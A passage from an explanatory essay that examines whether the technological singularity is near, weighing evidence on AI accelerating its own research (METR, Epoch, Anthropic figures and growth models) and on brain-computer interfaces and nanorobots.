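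Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney think the word fits badly for other reasons. They argued in *The Conversation* that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, because AI far exceeds us at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If they are right, no single date could mark when AI becomes "more intelligent than humans", though a judge could still date when it surpasses us in each ability.

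Bostrom compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which a traveller can cross without noticing any change. If he is right, people living through the singularity may not notice it begin, so Altman's impression is weak evidence either way. An undetectable start would not make the whole claim untestable, because people could find out later, as travellers do after crossing an event horizon. Bostrom himself thinks AI shows "first stirrings" of self-improvement, but that using it is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day, because it still cannot learn continually on the job.

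van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, interviewed two South African experts who agreed about the test but disagreed about the result. Their dispute is healthier than one over definitions, because more evidence could settle it. Altman suggested in 2025 that AI would surpass human intelligence in every field by 2030. That claim is easier to check, since a judge who fixes a list of fields now could assess it in a few years.

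### Three questions that nobody can prove?

Fisher and Severini argue that better-worded forecasts will not address the central disagreement. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to remake society, and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil consider the change inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom consider it likely. Weak skeptics such as Modis make their own long-range predictions using different curves, while strong ones such as the philosopher Margaret Boden distrust all long-range predictions.

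They argue that anyone who takes a position has to answer three questions. Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we recognise it? Over what span of time does it make sense to predict technology? Will innovation continue to outpace the bottlenecks that slow it, keep level with them, or fall behind? They hold that none of the answers can be proved scientifically.

No experiment could settle one part of Fisher and Severini's first question, whether a machine that behaves intelligently really understands anything. The claim about capability does not depend on that part, because a judge can measure performance on tests fixed in advance. The claim about superhuman cyborgs depends on it even less. Fisher and Severini point out that even if only biology can produce intelligence, non-biological additions might enhance a biological mind, so someone could believe that machines can never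 be intelligent and still expect the merger. They rightly warn that people will disagree over what counts as intelligence, but people can argue about that when choosing the tests, before anyone knows the results.

Graded forecasts provide direct evidence about how long a time span a forecast should cover. The economist Daron Acemoglu limits his estimates of AI's effects to ten years, while Kurzweil starts his curve at the Big Bang. Kurzweil's scores fell sharply between his ten-year and twenty-year predictions. One forecaster and two dates make a small sample, but with enough forecasters, researchers could measure how quickly accuracy falls as predictions reach further ahead. If technology forecasts proved worthless beyond twenty years, that would be an empirical finding, and it would count against Modis's milestones for 2078 and 2146 as well as Kurzweil's cosmic epochs.

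Fisher and Severini themselves cite measurements of bottlenecks, including an economic study which found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so each new idea takes more research than the last. Such figures can't prove that the next twenty years will resemble the past eighty. But no forecast can be proved in advance, including those for populations and pensions, and people still distinguish better forecasts from worse ones. Fisher and Severini ask for proof, a standard that would make almost any statement about the future philosophical.

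Fisher and Severini's thesis applies much better to the strong positions than to the weak ones. Kurzweil's confidence that his law holds throughout the history of the universe goes beyond anything he could measure, as does the conviction that all growth must follow an S-curve. Fisher and Severini place the heaviest burden of proof on people who claim to be absolutely sure that all three answers favour the transformation. The burden is far lighter for someone who gives a 12 per cent chance by 2045 and names a person to judge the outcome.

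Even a carefully worded forecast of superintelligence is hard to test, because believing the forecast can help make it come true. Companies and governments that expect superintelligence will race to be first, and a famous forecast may move billions of dollars. If 20 enhanced adults pass their tests in 2045, a judge could mark Kurzweil's forecast correct and still not know whether his law of accelerating returns was true or whether rich people who believed it had funded the result.

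## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

Both versions of the singularity rely on progress that speeds up further progress, whether programs or enhanced people do the designing. Good could only reason about this loop, but economists and testers can now measure parts of it because AI companies use their own models to build the next ones.

### Three ways to grow

Suppose A is the level a technology has reached, for example the efficiency of AI software, and the speed of progress depends on that level:

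dA/dt = kA^p

Here k sets the starting speed, and the exponent p measures how much past progress helps or hinders the next step. Doubling the level doubles the speed if p is 1, less than doubles it if p is lower, and more than doubles it if p is higher. Every case in the table starts at level 1 and grows at first by 50 per cent a year, compounded continuously.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
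|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 7.39 | Infinite |

With p at 0.5, progress never stops, but its percentage rate falls to 25 per cent a year by the time the level reaches 4. With p at 1, the rate stays at 50 per cent. With p at 1.5, the rate is 100 per cent at level 4 and 200 per cent at level 16, and the formula reaches infinity after four years, which no real technology would do. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent a singularity in this strict sense, but he thinks computers are so far from their physical limits that the result could come reasonably close to one.

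Good's intelligence explosion requires the growth in the last column, at least until machines are far beyond people. Kurzweil's law, as Fisher and Severini read it, predicts constant exponential growth, which requires only the middle column. His older double exponential falls between the middle and last columns, because its percentage growth rate keeps rising but the curve never reaches infinity. Critics such as Modis and Thorstad expect the growth in the first column, or a ceiling.

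In the middle column, the level rises by 65 per cent every year, so no year stands out. Choosing a date on that curve requires an outside comparison, such as Kurzweil's between computers and human brains. In the last column, the formula itself gives a date at which the level becomes infinite, though that date may be distant. With p at 1.1 and the same start, this happens after 20 years.

Growth can also switch from one exponential to a faster one. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson, who estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thinks superhuman machines could cause another switch, after which the economy would double every month or even every week. Growth would accelerate during such a switch and then settle at the new rate, but for a while people could not distinguish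 it from the growth in the last column.

### Ideas get harder to find, but AI can help to look

The best-known evidence for a low p is a study of research productivity by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors (2020). It found that the number of researchers needed to double the density of transistors on a chip has grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s, a figure repeated in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026). Chip density still kept doubling because the industry kept adding researchers. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with steady exponential growth, as long as research funding keeps rising.

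In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists and AI researchers (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examine what happens when AI can help with AI research. They start from Bloom's result that the exponent is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI algorithms have also found it too low for progress to accelerate unaided. But AI has a second loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable models, and those models help to find better algorithms. If the effects of the two loops add up to more than 1, AI progress speeds up even if companies add no more people or computing power, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration.

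Fully automating AI research would not guarantee a runaway loop of improvement. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the hypothesis that systems able to run the whole development cycle would set off such a loop. Cunningham and colleagues reply that a fully automated laboratory could still slow down if each improvement makes the next much harder to find. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, express the condition in terms of the returns to research. If doubling research input doubles software efficiency, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, they are 2. A loop that runs on software alone needs returns above 1.

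### Two yardsticks for progress

METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from one-second chores to research problems that take experts up to eight hours. This let it place GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same scale as models that write complex programs.

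METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After the test was revised in early 2026, a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the pace at tenfold a year. The post attributes the faster growth to companies rapidly increasing the computing they used for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. This explanation doesn't involve AI improving itself, and according to the post, growth would slow again once reinforcement learning became a large part of companies' budgets.

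The measurements are also noisy. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, about the same as older models. METR's uncertainty range extended beyond 20 hours, which METR put down to a shortage of data. By May 2026 METR was warning that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

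The other common yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from the results of many benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, counts 37. Epoch thinks a faster trend began in early 2024, and outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, on that trend. Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months with the same model. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version gives more weight to coding and to multi-step tasks carried out by a program, while Epoch's gives more weight to progress in advanced mathematics. He considers the coding skills more important for starting a feedback loop. Until somebody compares the two lists of benchmarks, the sudden acceleration on Anthropic's index alone may come from the choice of tests.

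### What the laboratories report

AI companies report dramatic figures, but outsiders can check few of them. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic says that its Claude models write 80 per cent of its code, up from less than 5 per cent before it released its coding tool, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. Both figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They measure code production, which can rise eightfold without progress rising as much.

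Cunningham and colleagues highlight a more relevant figure from the same work, in which Favaro and Clark compared how well Claude and human researchers chose the next step in a piece of AI research. In April 2026 Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the 2025 models. In September Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to ratings by the company's own models. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, observes that on Anthropic's graph AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

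OpenAI's spending follows a similar pattern. In a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces, the median OpenAI researcher used almost no AI in February 2026, about $150 worth a day in June and roughly $600 worth by late August. That shows heavy use, but spending is a cost of research and gives little information about the results.

Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer who says he expects "incredibly rapid" progress, relies on a different set of OpenAI figures. OpenAI grouped its internal research tasks by how long they would take a person. Its models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time on tasks of less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. Naam estimates from Epoch's index that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should have a horizon of around four hours on METR's benchmark, which is 16 times as long.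 He admits that the tasks are not the same, but the gap is still a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of research project that a model can take over.

METR has tried to measure AI's contribution more directly, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster, and that each further one per cent took about 16 hours of human work. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, started from a recent record and contributed little. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit and leaves the rest to people.

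The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, thinks the easier research problems may be enough for AI to speed up its own development. He argues that AI suddenly became powerful in mathematics by working with extraordinary persistence on problems within its reach, and that AI research is similar work. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later OpenAI said that one of its models had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The comparison is weakest when it comes to checking results. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, but the only way to find out whether a new design for a large model works may be to train one.

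### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength by multiplying three quantities. The first is the returns to research, which they set at 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and computing that companies devote to research. The second is the effect of better algorithms on capability. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to Epoch's index. The third, and least certain, is how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1, which requires each point to raise productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

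They test this by comparing two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56, more than half of what it needs.

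Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Their own estimate of algorithmic progress may be too low, because a later estimate by Anson Ho, which covers more of the development process, is tenfold a year. The result of the same formula depends heavily on which of these figures are used.

| Gain in productivity from AI | Strength if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Strength if they improve 10-fold a year |
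|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, in the top left of the table. The bottom right corner is a runaway, but it requires the highest estimate of both inputs and research inputs that still only triple each year. That assumption is doubtful, because OpenAI says that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. If inputs are rising faster, the returns are lower and the loop is weaker. On balance the loop is probably below the threshold, but the uncertainty covers most of the distance between Naam's position and Good's. METR (2026), in a note by two people who co-wrote the paper, calls the calibration "very loose" and does not rule out an extended and rapid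 acceleration.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At a strength of 0.56, every point of progress that comes from people and computing eventually brings another 0.56 of a point through better AI researchers, which brings 0.31 more, and so on. The total is about 2.3 points, so progress would settle at about 2.3 times its old rate. At a strength of 0.5, it would settle at twice the old rate. A laboratory that doubles its pace because of AI has therefore shown that the loop exists, but the loop may have only half the strength needed for an explosion.

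The strength of the loop probably also changes over time. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

### Experiments, chips and power

A feedback loop can also weaken after a strong start. AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, and by one estimate OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. If AI produced a hundred times as many ideas but the company had the same number of chips, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested.

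Better algorithms may also need more chips to deliver their full benefit. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved faster for very large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing. They suggest this limit may not be fixed, because researchers may have found algorithms suited to huge training runs precisely because companies kept doing bigger runs, and a shortage of chips might push researchers to look for other kinds.

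AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them to almost nothing. The whole process becomes about twice as efficient, then stops improving until somebody speeds up the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI does best on tasks whose results a program can easily check. Inside the laboratory, a spurt could look for months like the start of an intelligence explosion.

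Global AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so chips have not run short yet. But adding more chips requires power plants, money and local consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite the *Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. The Korea Times column makes the same point with the atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for only 4 per cent of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while 80 per cent went on plants to make uranium and plutonium. The comparison suits a robot factory or a brain implant better than software, which needs much less new machinery for each improvement.

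### The test inside Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research, and the company has used a sustained doubling in the pace of progress as its test. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusions. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

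Anthropic then gave METR much wider access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. The main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on the company's own index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with a guess of 80 per cent. If that is right, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

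These results are the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but there are serious reservations about them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's own. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent period look fast by comparison. METR therefore widened its range for the acceleration to between 1.3 and 3 times. In informal polls, staff told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster employees do not necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount.

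Outsiders also have to take much of the evidence on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that details of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". METR takes no payment for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

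METR's researchers are divided over how to read the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks that Anthropic has passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and adds that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He also concedes that the public models alone would support a calmer reading, with one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Within weeks, successive estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9, and part of the last rise came from adding unreleased models to the data.

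People are still part of this loop. METR found that Anthropic's staff use the models mainly as assistants and that fully autonomous contributions are still minor, though there are signs they will soon matter more. Engineers are using good software to produce better software, without implants. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports Vinge's idea of intelligence amplification about as well as it supports Good's idea of a self-designing machine.

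### What yes and no would look like

As of the end of 2026, AI is probably speeding up AI research, at least at one company. Nobody has yet measured whether this feedback loop could keep accelerating without extra people and chips, which is the question that matters to Good's argument.

If AI is speeding up its own development, the first sign would be a faster pace. Anthropic's figure of 1.9 would rise to 3, then to 5 or more, while its staff and computing kept growing at their current rates. A pace that levelled off near 2 would fit a feedback loop about half as strong as necessary, or one of Hanson's switches to a faster exponential. If the pace fell back towards 1, the acceleration would have been a growth spurt or the result of a slow baseline.

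Companies could test the loop directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest trials that randomly give some research teams extra computing and others extra AI labour. A company could also give half its teams the newest model and the other half the previous one. If the models differed by one point on the index, a self-sustaining loop would require the teams with the newest model to do about 15 per cent more research than the others. The share of long projects that models finish alone, which Naam found to be zero at Anthropic, would also have to rise.

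A weak runaway would be hard to recognise. Starting from the same level, growth with p at 1.1 is only about 5 per cent ahead of an ordinary exponential after two years and 26 per cent ahead after four, well within the uncertainty of METR's estimate. A chip shortage would show whether a runaway was under way sooner than more benchmarks would. If progress kept accelerating for a year or two while computing power stayed flat, the loop would by definition be sustaining itself. If progress instead slowed along with the supply of chips, much of the earlier progress had come from adding chips.

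Cunningham and colleagues think the AI abilities that improve algorithms could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, and on average the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. A broad acceleration would change those numbers. It would also have to reach slow fields such as medicine, where engineers and doctors would develop any link between a brain and a computer.

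## Can machines make people superhuman?

Brain-computer interfaces carry signals from the brain to a computer, or from a computer to the brain. Nearly all the evidence on them comes from patients, and surgeons have so far implanted them mainly in people who have lost speech, movement, hearing or sight. A device could restore a lost ability partly, restore it fully, or let its owner exceed every unaided human. Only the last would make someone a superhuman cyborg. Success at restoring lost abilities is weak evidence that a device could do this, because a healthy brain already does what the device replaces.

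### Speech, typing and cursors

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed records of an implant in daily use. It describes a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech. When he tries to talk, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he intends, and a language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

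In less than two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. He averaged 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2 per cent of the words right.

The system was less accurate in everyday use. Of his 183,060 sentences, 53 per cent were exactly right the first time and another 13 per cent were right after he corrected them. His sentences averaged about eleven words, so at 99.2 per cent word accuracy, with errors spread evenly, about 92 per cent of them would have been perfect. Part of the gap is explained by the older decoders he used for most of the period, and accuracy also fell when he was tired or spoke at length.

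*Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of implant research, puts smartphone typing at 36 words a minute and conversation at 160. By those figures he communicates faster than a typical person types on a phone, but at about a third of the speed of conversation. The review's two fastest earlier results were 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and 62 with a vocabulary of 125,000. Each came from one woman, and each had about a quarter of the words wrong. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, a Mandarin system trained on ten days of data reached 49.7 characters a minute, with 73.1 per cent of them correct.

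Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second, a score that combines how quickly and how accurately a user hits targets. Card's participant reached 2.9. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that people scored 4.8 to 6.4 with a mouse and less than 0.5 with Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery.

Neuralink, the implant company co-founded by Elon Musk, reports much higher scores. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's own publications, says able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. Several of Neuralink's participants have reached that range, and one, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. Others typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of their ten fingers.

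Neuralink's figure for the mouse is well above the independent one, so the two tests probably measure different things, and a fair comparison has to use a single test. On Neuralink's test, Nick did slightly better than an average person with a mouse. That is the closest any implant result comes to outperforming healthy people, but the best mouse users are well above average.

### Senses and memory

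The most successful sensory implant is the cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical pulses that stimulate the auditory nerve. About a million people have received one. Many can follow a conversation in a quiet room, though most find noisy rooms and music much harder than people with normal hearing do.

Artificial sight is far behind natural sight. Frank Holz and colleagues (2025) reported a trial of a tiny light-sensitive chip placed under the retina in 38 people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Special glasses film the scene and project it onto the chip in infrared light. After a year, the researchers could assess 32 of the participants, and 26 of those read noticeably smaller letters than before. They saw no colours, read slowly and relied on the glasses to magnify the text.

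Touch can also help patients control a machine. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues (2021) worked with one paralysed man who moved a robotic arm through electrodes in his brain. When the arm sent signals back to the part of his cortex that handles touch, his median time for a grasping task fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2.

Memory prostheses come closer to raising intelligence. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) studied 25 people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures. The patients memorised lists of words. Software learned to recognise brain activity that usually preceded forgetting, and stimulated the side of the temporal lobe whenever that activity appeared. The patients became about 15 per cent more likely to recall a word. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) worked with a smaller group and based the stimulation on each patient's own firing patterns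 in the hippocampus, a structure essential for new memories. They reported gains of around 35 per cent.

Both studies compared the same patients with and without stimulation. Neither included healthy volunteers, so the gains may come from repairing memory that epilepsy had damaged. Patients could also have reproduced the whole list without stimulation by writing it down.

The clearest attempt to exceed normal human abilities, and one of the oldest, dates from 2002, when surgeons connected 100 electrodes to a nerve in the arm of Kevin Warwick, a healthy engineer who wanted to become a cyborg. The electrodes delivered readings from ultrasonic sensors to the nerve as pulses, which let Warwick judge his distance from objects while blindfolded. Unaided people lack that sense, though a vibrating pad on the skin could convey much the same information.

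| Ability | Who | Result | Healthy people | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech as text | One man with ALS | 56 words a minute | About 160 in conversation | Partly restored |
| Typing | Neuralink participants | Up to 40 words a minute | 36 on a smartphone | Matches phone typing, by the company's figures |
| Cursor control | Neuralink's Nick | Over 10 bits per second | 8 to 10 with a mouse on the same scale | Matches an average user, by the company's figures |
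| Hearing | About a million people | Conversation in quiet rooms | Also follow speech in noise | Partly restored |
| Reading | 32 people with macular degeneration | 26 improved | Read fast and without magnification | Partly restored |
| Word recall | 25 people with epilepsy | About 15 per cent better | Not compared | Unknown |
| Sensing distance by ultrasound | One healthy man | Worked while blindfolded | Lack the sense | Exceeds, in one narrow respect |

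### Trials and plans at the end of 2026

Apart from cochlear implants, these devices are still rare. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) estimated that only about a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted brain-computer interface in a clinical trial. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and says it now has more than 30. It reports no serious side effects caused by the device, although electrode threads slipped out of place in its first patient, Noland Arbaugh. The company says later changes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants.

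On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind companies use to support an application to sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant, and that the company has not said how many people will take part or when the trial will end.

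Plans for enhancement are much vaguer than plans for treatment. Musk has said that Neuralink's long-term purpose is symbiosis with AI, but its trials admit people with paralysis or severe speech loss. Merge Labs, backed by Sam Altman and OpenAI, raised $252 million in its first funding round, and according to Infobae it has not said publicly what it intends to offer. Bridge Neurotech, a competitor that grew out of the same non-profit laboratory, raised $13.5 million. In a joint statement, Bridge and the chip maker Butterfly Network mention restoring function and expanding human capabilities, and say that a first study is enrolling participants.

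Both companies rely on ultrasound, which detects changes in blood flow from sound waves that bounce off moving red blood cells. Blood flow usually rises where neurons have been active. The method could cover far more of the brain than electrodes can. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), from the company Aleph, argues that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of it. So far Aleph has published a detailed image of blood vessels through an intact skull, which is a long way from decoding thoughts. Blood flow also lags behind neural activity by a second or more, a serious problem for any device that has to keep up with thinking.

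### How far the nanorobots have come

Nobody has built the robots that Kurzweil expects to travel through the brain's capillaries in the 2030s, but separate laboratories have built devices that do parts of the job.

In late 2025, engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described programmable robots that sense temperature, compute and swim. The robots measure about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, too large to pass through a capillary, which is about as wide as a red blood cell (8 micrometres). They also run on light, which is scarce inside a skull.

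In the same year, a group led by Deblina Sarkar at MIT came closer to Kurzweil's description. It attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected them into the blood of mice. The immune cells carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain. There, powered by near-infrared light from outside, the devices stimulated nearby neurons. This showed that electronics can reach the brain and affect neurons without surgery. But the devices did not record from neurons, exchange messages or compute, and they went to the inflamed area, whereas Kurzweil's proposal requires them throughout the cortex.

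International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* reports that Kurzweil has since become an adviser to Subsense. The company plans a simpler method, sending nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and controlling them with magnetic coils in a headset. The particles are not robots, because all the control would come from the headset. Subsense showed a non-working mock-up of the headset at the company forum where it announced his role. Kurzweil now has a professional stake in this technology, which is a reason to judge it by other people's results.

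By a rough calculation, connecting a tenth of the human cortex to machines by 2045 would require neural recording technology to improve about eight times as fast as it has since the 1950s. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and current implants have around 1,000 electrodes. With one channel per neuron, the number of channels would have to grow 1.6-million-fold, which is almost 21 doublings in 19 years, or one every 11 months. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. At that rate, 21 doublings would take about 150 years. Kurzweil can answer that nanorobots would start a new S-curve, and optical methods in animals have already beaten the old trend. But he would need a new method that improves at the faster rate, and that method has not yet been used beyond mice.

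### Would a faster link help?

Musk's case for implants in healthy people is that we think much faster than we can communicate. In *Living Together* (2017), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence estimated that a brain performs perhaps 10¹⁸ calculations per second but communicates only about 100 bits per second. The ratio is about 10¹⁶, whereas for a computer it is about 10. If slow communication is what limits us, a faster connection should let people use much more of their brain's power and keep pace with AI.

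Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech deny that people have so much waiting to be expressed. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024; published in *Neuron* in 2025), they estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Meister explained the figure to *The Transmitter* as a choice among roughly a thousand strings of letters that the typist could produce in the next second.

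Finger speed does not seem to be what limits people to about 10 bits per second. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record holder memorized one in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, while barely moving. The twelve activities surveyed range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, so 10 is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The senses gather about a billion bits per second.

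Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain will communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, however many electrodes he has, and suggest that he use a telephone. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the study, told Scientific American that nature seems to have built in a speed limit that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass". Counted the same way, Card's participant communicates at a little under 5 bits per second, so an implant could roughly double his rate before reaching 10.

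Much of the criticism concerns what they left out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who studies movement, called their findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could run at much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). He and Andrew Pruszynski later published this objection. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises their argument that the unconscious control of movement occupies most of the nervous system's neurons.

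Paradromics, an implant company with an interest in the answer, estimates the information rate of human posture at 465 bits per second in *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*. It takes 14 groups of joints, gives each ten possible positions and samples them ten times a second. The calculation assumes that every joint could be in any position at every moment, regardless of where it was a tenth of a second earlier. A realistic figure would be much lower, though it could still exceed 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister avoid the same mistake for typing by accounting for the predictability of English instead of counting the keys. Paradromics is more convincing when it says that patients want to see and move for themselves, since a spoken description of the Grand Canyon is a poor substitute for looking at it. This supports restoring abilities but has little to do with merging with AI.

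Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes three meanings of "bandwidth": the signals a device can record, the brain states that software can tell apart, and the information a person selects and confirms. A gain in one need not bring an equal gain in the next. The brain may activate several candidate words that the speaker then rejects, so a device that transmitted every candidate would send more data without expressing more of what the person meant. Jiang expects large early gains, because implants bypass damaged nerves, and much smaller gains later.

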